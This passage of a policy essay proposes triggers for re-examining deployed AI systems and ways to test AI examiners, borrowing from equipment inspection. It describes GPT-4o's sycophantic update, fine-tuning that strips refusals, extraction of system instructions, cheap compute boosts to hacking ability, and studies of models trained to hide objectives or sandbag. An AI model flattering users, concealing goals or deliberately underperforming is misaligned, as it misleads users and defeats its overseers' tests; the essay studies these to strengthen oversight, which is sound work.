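The combined version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it.

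The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An examiner who only reran OpenAI's tests would have passed this update. But OpenAI's published standard for model behaviour already had a section against sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). An examiner who worked from that standard would probably have written the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked.

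OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a rule that required an examination only when the developer considered a change important would not have triggered one. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a sensible warning, but examiners can't examine every launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Examining all five, at 20 business days each, would have taken 100 of roughly 240 working days, without covering any minor updates.

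The Sunday night repair is also a reason for caution, because the flattering version would have stayed in use longer if every change had to wait for an examiner. A developer should be able to restore an examined version, or tighten a safeguard, immediately and have the examiner check it afterwards. The version OpenAI restored had been out of use for only a few days. A model restored after a year is closer to HSE's case of long disuse, because attackers may have learned new methods in the meantime.

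### Fine-tuning and changed instructions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on a small set of examples. It can damage safeguards because the same weights hold both the model's skills and its tendency to refuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this as the lack of a firewall between the two.

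A small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less.

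Training can also cause damage in areas unrelated to its subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect did not appear when the training requests stated that the flawed code was for a security class. Because nearly identical training data produced such different results, an examiner cannot safely judge a change by reading the data. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

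Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing its weights, as GPT-5.6 Sol's confirmation policy showed, and outsiders may have trouble detecting such changes. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the updated GPT-4o into revealing its system instructions, and compared them with those in use after the rollback. Fortune reports that he found differences that could have caused the flattery. The differences could also have come from OpenAI's repair on Sunday night, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

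### Sorting small changes from large ones

The easiest measure of a change is how much computing it took. The EU uses this to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set this limit high so that most fine-tuning stays below it. The test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a developer's own later training always counts as part of the same model's life.

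The limit may work well for allocating paperwork, but it would be a poor trigger for examinations. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning to improve a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, which is less than a thirtieth of the limit. Rewriting the system instructions takes no training.

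For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Article 3* instead defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. *Recital 128* adds that the change must be one that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or that alters the system's purpose. The modified system then counts as new and should have a new assessment.

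The US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers of medical devices that use AI to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided that the program still finds at least 95 per cent of fractures.

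This suits a device with one job and a clear right answer. A general assistant has thousands of uses, and people haven't agreed on what a good answer is for many of them. If a plan had let OpenAI retrain GPT-4o for helpfulness as long as its tests still looked good, the sycophantic update would have gone through. An AI examination scheme could still list a few routine changes in advance, such as updating the bank's opening hours, and specify a quick check for each.

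Measuring the difference in behaviour is more direct. The examiner sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Comparing only the two failure rates can miss changes, because a new version could start helping with 4 per cent of fraud requests and stop helping with a different 4 per cent, leaving the average unchanged. Such mixed changes are common. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do better overall but worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

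It is therefore better to compare the versions prompt by prompt. Some marks will differ by chance even between two runs of the same version, so the examiner runs each version twice and subtracts the chance differences:

D = d(old, new) − ½ × [d(old, old) + d(new, new)]

Here d is the share of prompts on which two runs get different marks. If a prompt fails with probability p on the old version and q on the new one, the expected value of D is the average of (p − q)² over all prompts. It is zero when no prompt's failure rate has changed.

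Suppose two runs of the bank's old assistant differ on 6 per cent of prompts, two runs of the new one differ on 8 per cent, and a run of the old differs from a run of the new on 14 per cent. D is then 7 per cent, the same as if the new version had completely reversed its behaviour on 7 per cent of the prompts and not changed on the rest. A scheme might require a full examination when D exceeds 2 per cent, and use enough prompts to distinguish 2 per cent from zero.

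Each release should always be compared with the last examined version. If each were compared only with the one before, ten releases that each changed 1 per cent of the marks could together change up to 10 per cent without triggering an alarm.

D measures only behaviour that the prompts cover, which is how GPT-4o's flattery was missed. The examiner can reduce this risk by showing people unlabelled pairs of answers from the two versions and asking what is different. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in tone and style. An experienced tester's doubt that nobody can explain should be reason enough for a fuller examination, even when D is close to zero.

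### When nobody announces a change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of drift. When the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were asked whether certain numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent between versions. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written also fell, from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

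Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would appear to have lost an ability that it might never have had. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composites and still found that accuracy fell, from 84 per cent to 51, when always giving the same answer would score 50. The code result was mostly due to formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which stopped the code from running when the test submitted the whole answer.

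The criticism is right about ability, but a change in a model's answers can matter even when the model has lost no ability. A bank whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have had a broken service in June, however capable the model still was. The examiner should treat such a result as a reason to begin an examination, and determine the cause during it.

Silent differences are still common, as shown by the Llama services that deviated from the reference weights. A daily check with fixed prompts can catch them, but it needs a sensible alarm level. If the check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, it will give about 18 false alarms a year and staff will soon ignore it. Requiring an alarm on two days in a row cuts this to about one a year, if the days are independent, but delays detection by a day.

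What people use a system for can change even if the system does not. OpenAI says that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Flattery that is only a nuisance to someone who wants a recipe can be dangerous to someone asking whether to stop taking their medicine. A test that suited the way people used ChatGPT a year earlier would therefore no longer have been adequate.

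Banks already measure a similar change in their loan applicants with the population stability index. For each category of applicants, they subtract the old share from the new share and multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. They then add up the results across categories. By convention, a total above 0.25 means a major change and a total below 0.1 means little change.

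Suppose that at the last examination 70 per cent of conversations with the bank's assistant were about accounts, 20 per cent about complaints, 9 per cent about loans and 1 per cent about investments, which nobody had tested. If investments rise to 12 per cent and the other shares shrink roughly in proportion, the index is about 0.29 and the bank would notice. If investments rise only to 5 per cent, the index is about 0.07. By the usual convention that is little change, although the share of conversations involving advice the examiner never checked has grown fivefold. For untested uses, a simple limit works better, such as requiring a new check as soon as any of them passes 2 per cent of conversations.

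Kapusta and colleagues recommend "periodic or event-driven revalidation" for military AI for similar reasons. They also list worn sensors and failing motors among the causes, so a robot's performance can change through physical wear as well as in all the ways a chatbot's can.

### Systems that learn while in use

If a system changed its weights as people used it, its last examination report would become a little more out of date each day. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, no frontier model did this on a large scale as of January 2026, though commercial pressure towards it was strong.

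Its example is a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies users. When the assistant refuses a request, some people reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals and need the answer for their work. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant could learn that objections to a refusal are usually justified and refuse less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

This argument isn't based on measurements, but the GPT-4o episode gives it some support. Training on users' ratings seems to have made that model more agreeable after a single update, and a system that learned continuously would receive the same kind of signal every day.

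The Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its examined state, logging what it learns, and keeping safety behaviour in a part of the system that does not learn. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. Under constant testing, a system that learns from every conversation may learn to pass the tests. An examiner could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, then discarding it. The examiner could also calculate D each month between the frozen copy and the last examined one, and apply the same 2 per cent limit.

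EU law would be more permissive. Under Recital 128, learning in use is not a substantial modification if the provider fixed the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. That is reasonable for a heating controller that adjusts itself within set temperatures, but it is hard to see how anyone could list in advance everything a language model might learn.

Memory features need a check too, even though they don't change the model's weights. ChatGPT can recall facts from a person's earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made the flattery worse. An examiner who always starts with an empty account would miss this, so some test accounts should have months of invented history.

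### More capability from the same weights

A model can become more capable after release even if its developer doesn't change it. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the methods known in 2023 for improving a trained model and sorted them into five kinds: giving the model tools, prompting it better, building a scaffold around it, generating several answers and selecting the best, and fine-tuning it on newly generated data. To compare the methods, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For example, if a web browser helps a model as much as using five times the training compute would have, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some above 20. These figures are based on published results, so they depend on which successes researchers chose to publish.

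In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a freely downloadable model's success rate on problems from a school hacking competition by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. They used the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip and no outside help. The result shows that someone with a modest budget can improve on the score in an examiner's report. It does not establish that the model could break into a real company, because the test had only 36 problems, all designed for teenagers.

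The best recent evidence concerns token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than published tests usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains and AISI's results on hacking tasks. The time horizons here are for an 80 per cent success rate, whereas METR's were for 50 per cent.

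| Test | Usual or smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Hacking tasks, current frontier | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 percentage points |
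| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the average gain was about one and a half problems. The gains on software were small partly because the token budgets were already large. AISI found an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget.

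Extra computing seems to help most when the model can find out whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but somebody following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks. Extra computing is therefore a more urgent concern for hacking than for biology, at least while the model cannot run experiments itself.

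These researchers read the scores at both budgets from the same long runs, rather than retesting an old model months later with a new method. Their results are therefore best seen as a measure of how much an examination with a small token budget can miss. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an ordinary criminal could afford.

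Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. An examiner who tracks progress on a small budget will therefore overestimate how long a safety margin will last and schedule the next examination too late.

The earlier example of a model that scores 36 per cent on hacking tasks, with a danger threshold of 60 per cent, can illustrate a workable trigger. When someone publishes a promising method, the examiner tries it on a sample of the tasks. If the score reaches 48 per cent, halfway to the threshold, a full examination should follow. If it reaches 60 per cent, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before the full examination takes place.

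### Who keeps watch

A new elicitation method can prompt an early examination only if someone notices it, and the developer is the obvious candidate because it knows its own model best. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU's code already requires developers to test with state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the same code, also directs companies to look for serious incidents in research papers, social media, press reports and incident databases. A company that finds a material improvement in testing methods must update its model report within a "reasonable amount of time".

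A developer that finds a new elicitation method has to pay for new tests and may have to restrict a profitable product, so it has little reason to look hard for one. It may also never hear of a method that a rival keeps secret. An examiner who works for several developers would see more methods and have less to lose by reporting them, though confidentiality agreements could prevent the examiner from testing one client's model with a method learned from another.

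A public body could collect methods from everyone. AISI already does part of this work and shares its results with international partners. The European Commission was less well prepared when it published the code. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the Commission's AI Office was so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a special unit to do it.

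It would probably be best for the public body to announce important methods and for each developer to have a deadline for trying them, perhaps ten working days. Developers would still have to report the methods they found themselves. Some methods would help attackers if they became public, so the body would need a private channel to examiners and developers.

### One discovery and many similar models

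When a crack turns up in one aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator of that type to inspect or repair its aircraft. This works well because aircraft of one type have the same design. AI models from different companies are less alike, but the EU's code still counts a serious incident or near miss in "a similar model" as a possible reason for reassessment.

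Whether two models count as similar depends on the discovery. If someone finds a way around a filter, every system that uses the filter is at risk, however different the underlying models are. If fine-tuning has introduced a hidden fault, systems built on the same weights need checking. A better scaffold is a concern for any model capable enough to use it. AISI's results suggest starting with the newest models, since older ones gained less from extra room to work.

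A full examination of every similar model would be expensive and mostly unnecessary, and a quick trial costs far less. Running AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks with five attempts at each takes 355 runs, or about $3,550 at $10 a run. Trying a new method on 40 models would therefore cost roughly $142,000, less than half the lowest estimate for a single audit by Brundage and colleagues. The examiners could then concentrate on the models whose scores had jumped. Staff time would add to the cost, and some models are more expensive to run, but the difference is large enough that one discovery should normally lead to a trial on every similar model and a full examination of only a few.

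Open-weight models need a different response because anyone can download them, and the developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copies or add a filter to them. Re-examination can still warn the people whom misuse would endanger, but it cannot make the model safer.

### Deciding what each event requires

The same event can justify a quick check for one system and a full examination for another, so the competent person should write the triggers into the examination scheme in advance. A full examination need not repeat every earlier test. The EU's code lets a company reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and a bank that has changed only its complaints tool should not have to pay for new biology tests. The limits in this table are illustrative.

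| What has happened | Quick check | Full examination of the affected parts | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer restores an examined version or tightens a safeguard | Confirm the version; repeat conduct tests within a week | If the version was out of use for over six months, or the tests reveal new failures | Make the change at once |
| Routine change listed in the scheme | Compare with the last examined version | If D exceeds 2%, or a tester has a doubt that nobody can explain | Hold the change until the comparison is finished |
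| Fine-tuning or rewritten instructions outside the list | Compare, and ask people what is different | Always for conduct and safeguards; for capability too if scores rise | Hold the change |
| New tool, wider permission or looser filter | None | Always | Hold the change |
| Fixed prompts get different answers without any announced change | Repeat the next day; ask the provider what changed | If the alarm recurs and the provider cannot show that the examined version is running | Switch off tools that could do serious harm |
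| An untested use passes 2% of conversations | Read a sample of them | If the sample contains a serious failure, or the share keeps rising | Limit that use |
| A system that learns in use moves away from its examined state | Compare a frozen copy each month | If D exceeds 2% | Return to the examined copy |
| Someone finds a better elicitation method | Try it on a sample of tasks within ten working days | If it uses up half the margin below the danger threshold | Strengthen safeguards if the score crosses the threshold |
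| Serious incident, near miss or successful attack on this system | None | Always | Switch off the part involved |
| The same, on a similar system | Try the same attack or task | If it works here too | Keep the system in use during the check |

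## Judging whether an examiner is competent

British law requires a competent person to examine a crane or a boiler, but it does not define "competent". For lifting equipment, HSE relies on a code of practice. Under the code, an examiner should have enough practical and theoretical knowledge and experience to find defects, judge how far each one affects safety, and decide whether the equipment can stay in use. An examiner who finds every scratch on a crane hook but can't tell which one will become a crack may stop the crane needlessly or let the hook break.

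An examiner must know the specific equipment being examined. ALLMI's *Thorough Examiner Competency*, guidance from the trade association for lorry-mounted cranes, takes practical knowledge to mean hands-on experience of how the machine works, how it is repaired and what commonly goes wrong with it. Theoretical knowledge covers the law, the standards and the machine's hydraulic, mechanical and electrical systems. A good lift examiner may therefore not be competent to examine a lorry crane. Likewise, an expert on bias in chatbots may know too little about hacking to examine a model for hacking risks.

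### Accreditation and personal certificates

Most lift owners can't judge an examiner's knowledge themselves, so they look for accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks inspection companies against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. UKAS's *Accreditation for In-Service Inspection of Lifting Equipment* (2019) requires a company to work out what its inspectors need to know, train and assess them, and record how and when it authorised each person for each class of equipment.

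UKAS also grades inspectors by qualifications and experience. On powered equipment such as lifts, a technician with five years' experience may look for defects, but a more qualified engineer must approve any decision about what is acceptable. On hand-operated hoists, the least qualified inspectors need daily contact with a supervisor.

This division of work would suit AI examinations. Junior staff could run thousands of attacks on a bank's assistant and record the results. Deciding whether a 2 per cent success rate is tolerable requires someone who understands both statistics and bank fraud. UKAS also requires a company that relies on information from someone else to be able to show how it verified that information. An AI examiner who reuses the developer's test results should have to do the same.

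Inspectors can also hold personal certificates, which are common in non-destructive testing (looking for flaws without damaging the part, for example by sending ultrasound through a weld). But a certificate or a grade doesn't show what proportion of flaws its holder finds. To measure that, somebody has to test the inspector on parts whose flaws are known to the tester but not to the inspector.

### A blind trial of twenty inspectors

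HSE set up a trial of ultrasonic inspectors in 1997, partly because plants had failed after inspections missed important defects. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001) describe the trial in *Non-Destructive Testing*. Companies put forward 20 inspectors, who all held the same level of certificate and averaged 15 years' experience. They examined steel pieces containing realistic artificial flaws, mounted so that access was as awkward as on a real site. They also examined a boiler taken out of service because of cracks. Afterwards the organisers cut up the pieces to see what flaws they actually contained.

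Sixteen of the inspectors examined enough of the pieces to be compared fairly on 20 flaws. The best three found 14 each (70 per cent), the worst found six (30 per cent), and the average was about 56 per cent. They did much better on a simple straight weld, where all of them found two of the three flaws and only one missed the third. False alarms were rare.

Some of the spread is luck. An inspector with an average chance of finding each flaw would score from 7 to 15 out of 20 about 95 per cent of the time, so the scores can't reliably rank the people in the middle. But some flaws were easy or hard for everyone, which reduces the variation due to chance, and the differences at the extremes are probably partly real. *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016) reports that many other trials have found differences between inspectors with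 the same qualifications, especially on difficult inspections.

Sending a second inspector helps less than the average detection rate suggests. Two average inspectors would together find 81 per cent of the flaws if they missed flaws independently. But three of the 20 flaws were so hard that only one of the 16 inspectors found each of them. A random pair would have had a one-in-eight chance of including the inspector who found any particular one of these.

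Credentials were a poor guide to how well inspectors did on the boiler. Three inspectors gave results close to what the organisers found when they cut it up, and neither age, years of experience nor qualifications distinguished them from the rest. Only one of the three knew that type of boiler well. Three people are too few to prove much, but a buyer would have had little reason to trust an inspector chosen by years of service.

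HSE then ran a second trial to measure the effect of better training and procedures. *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry*, from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), reports that differences between inspectors were large enough to hide any benefit. McGrath and colleagues, however, report that detection more than doubled in some cases where the flaw or the part was complex. Both accounts could be right, because a large improvement in a few complex cases can be hard to see in an average across inspectors who vary this much.

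In a third trial, the better inspectors tended to score higher on a test of mechanical understanding and lower on scales of cautiousness and original thinking. The result for original thinking may not carry over to AI. Original thinkers may miss a crack if they depart from a proven ultrasonic procedure, but examiners of AI models have to depart from the procedure to find faults that its author did not think of.

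Practical tests can probably identify good inspectors better than general certificates do. Inspectors of steel tend to overestimate the height of small flaws and underestimate that of large ones. With perfect measurement, the reading would rise by 1 mm for each extra millimetre of flaw height. In HSE's first trial, it rose by only 0.24 mm on average. In the validation process for the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it rose by 0.42 mm among all the inspectors and by 0.85 mm among those who were certified. The steel at Sizewell was thicker and the flaws were larger than in HSE's trial, so the fair comparison is between the two Sizewell figures. The gap between them may overstate how well the test identifies good inspectors if the same measurements decided who passed.

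### Probability of detection

Engineers rate an inspection by its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. According to BINDT's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report* (2022), the idea came from American aerospace in 1972, because cracks of about 6 mm could be critical in an airframe. The industry usually wants to know what size of flaw an inspection finds at least 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence.

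An inspector can show, with 95 per cent confidence, at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a flaw of a particular size by finding all 29 flaws of that size in a test. An inspector with only a 90 per cent chance of finding each one would do this with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws.

Such results apply only to the conditions of the test. HSE's *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves* warns that people apply figures measured on pipes to plates, or quote figures from one thickness of steel for a whole range of thicknesses.

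For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the size of a flaw is how often a fault appears. An examiner who runs 200 independent trials and recognises every failure is 95 per cent likely to detect a fault that appears in 1.5 per cent of them. The chance falls to 63 per cent if the fault appears in 0.5 per cent of trials, and to 18 per cent if it appears in 0.1 per cent. Extra trials do not help if the examiner never thinks of the kind that would reveal the fault.

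The detection rate also determines how reliable a clean report is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious defect, and that examiners do as well as HSE's average inspector and never raise a false alarm. They find 56 of the defective models and pass the other 44, along with the 900 sound ones. A model with a clean report then has a 4.7 per cent chance of being defective, down from 10 per cent before the examination. That is a real improvement, but few customers would guess that a model described as "passed" still carried that much risk.

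### Models with planted secrets

AI researchers have begun to hold blind trials, which they call auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

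Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. They could test its behaviour, and some could also study its internal activity and search its training data. Three teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

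Three successes in four attempts are weak evidence of examiners' skill, because the true success rate could be as low as 25 per cent. Lack of access to the training data also explains the failure at least as well as lack of skill, so a highly competent team might also have wrongly passed the model. The result is more useful as a warning about access, since outside examiners of commercial models seldom get to search the training data.

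An examiner who measures capabilities faces a different kind of concealment, called sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An examiner who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the hidden ability, but further training on a few good examples often recovered it in full.

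A later game gave less encouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI and other organisations prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based on prompts alone failed to detect models that imitated a weaker model well. Further training recovered hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

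An examiner can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack without first establishing whether it was hiding the ability. If a little training brings the ability out, someone who steals the weights could train it the same way. Training the model on the task before measuring it should therefore prevent many false passes on capability tests.

### Automated examiners

Four human teams are too few to measure a detection rate, and assembling more is expensive. *AuditBench* (2026) instead uses an automated investigator, an AI agent that chooses and runs the auditing tools. The agent examined 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models, including how thoroughly they had trained them to conceal the behaviour. An examiner's score on models trained one way may therefore be a poor guide to performance on models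 trained another way, as with flaws in pipes and plates.

In 2025, Anthropic had already tried an automated investigator on its model with the hidden objective. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Even the combined version would have wrongly passed the model more than half the time. Newer agents may well do better, but the models they have to examine are also improving.

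An automated examiner can take the same test hundreds of times, so assessors can measure its detection rate much more precisely than a person's. But when its maker updates it, the old score may no longer apply, and the examiner needs testing again.

The people who use an automated investigator need testing as well. McGrath and colleagues describe two ways in which ultrasonic inspectors misuse automatic sizing software. Some trust the software and accept its wrong readings, while others distrust it and change readings that were right. A team good at finding defects by hand could get worse when it starts to rely on an automated investigator, so the test should cover the team and its tools together.

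### Routes to recognition

Several official and voluntary schemes would recognise AI examiners or auditors. The table compares what they look at.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | What it looks at | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess the risks of AI systems | Qualifications, technical staff, proposed methods, independence | State must set criteria by January 2028 |
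| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law | Information from the auditor, and rules of conduct | Registry due by January 2029 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies' AI management systems | Competence and procedures for auditing such systems | Published in 2025 |
| UK plan for an AI assurance profession | People who assess AI for others | A voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills, which could lead to certificates or a register | Announced in September 2025 |
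| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | Outside evaluators and the companies they test | Minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency | Published in late 2025 |

So far, none of these schemes requires an examiner to find a planted defect. ISO/IEC 42006 is the closest to ordinary accreditation, but the audits it covers check whether a company manages AI according to set procedures. A competent auditor of these procedures may not know how to get past a filter. AEF-1 deals with the conditions under which evaluators work, so an evaluator could satisfy it and still miss most defects.

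According to CalMatters, AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules for AI auditors, on certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. The exemption may be sensible for audits of internal controls, but regulation by the board does not make an accountant competent to test a model.

California could add a practical test without changing the law. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy requires an applicant to submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the state needs to verify its application. The state must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that take account of conduct casting doubt on its competence. The state could reasonably ask for blind trial results as evidence that an applicant's methods work. Otherwise it will have to judge competence mainly from degrees,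 job titles and descriptions of methods, although HSE's trial suggests that credentials can be a poor guide.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are at an early stage. They offer a procedure made up of interview questions, a rubric and a report template, which they tried on two real systems and discussed with six experts. The procedure uncovered problems in both systems, but the trials can't show how many it misses, because nobody had a complete list of what was wrong with either system.

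### Whether it is too early to license anyone

Business groups have argued against the California bills by citing the immaturity of the field. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, objected that California would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

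The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, drew the opposite conclusion from the letter: if the obstacle is that nobody has decided who may audit AI and by what standards, the state should set up a way to decide. The Chamber also doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier draft could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law instead gives the task to a state agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

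Some developers want to go further. OpenAI supported both California bills. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring regular independent evaluation and suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators. A draft federal bill from the same month, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have a federal centre license verification organisations and would require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year.

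Both sides accept that the field is young, but they disagree about whether licensing should wait for reliable methods or could help to produce them. Equipment inspection gives some support to each view. Ultrasonic inspectors were certified long before HSE measured how many flaws they found. Inspectors missed almost half the flaws in a hard test, yet their inspections may still have prevented many failures. But the certificates also hid the problem, because a plant owner had no way to know that one holder might find 30 per cent of the flaws and another 70 per cent.

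A licence could therefore be narrow. An examiner who has repeatedly recovered locked hacking abilities when allowed to train the model could be licensed for that task. Nobody has yet shown that they can reliably find whatever hidden objective a model may have, so a general licence to declare models safe would be premature. The federal draft and the Illinois audits mainly concern compliance, which needs less new science. But a compliance auditor still needs a qualified examiner when a developer's claims depend on model tests.

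### People, computing power and secrets

A licence is useful only if enough people can earn it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards. Assessors need to understand both AI and the danger they are examining, so a team examining biological risks needs a biologist and one examining cyber risks needs a security specialist. The Forum represents the companies under examination, which benefit from stressing how few outsiders are qualified. But auditors have similar complaints. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the work done in that role.

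Few organisations could afford such a team, and the same experts can often earn more by building models. An examiner could more realistically hire specialists for particular tests, as lift inspection companies already do. UKAS requires those companies to demonstrate that their subcontractors are competent. Under the same rule, an AI examiner that hired a well-known biologist could not rely on the biologist's reputation alone.

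Computing power also limits what examiners can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a great deal of time and computing. Further training is the best way to reveal hidden abilities, but it is also the hardest to arrange, because an examiner can train a closed model only on machines that the developer trusts. An examiner who can use this method but can't get access to such machines will give the same false passes as one who doesn't know the method.

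To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify some of that information. A biologist without a security clearance might be alarmed by information found in any textbook, or miss the one detail that matters. For subjects that involve classified information, the licence would probably have to go to a government body or to people with clearance. Outsiders could not check the test questions, but the government could publish how many planted defects the examiners found.

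### A proficiency test for AI examiners

A test for AI examiners could borrow much of its design from HSE's trial. The organisers would prepare a set of deployed systems, each with its own instructions, tools and filters. Some would contain a planted defect:

- a dangerous ability that appears only with a password or after further training;
- a hidden objective, with different training methods used in different systems;
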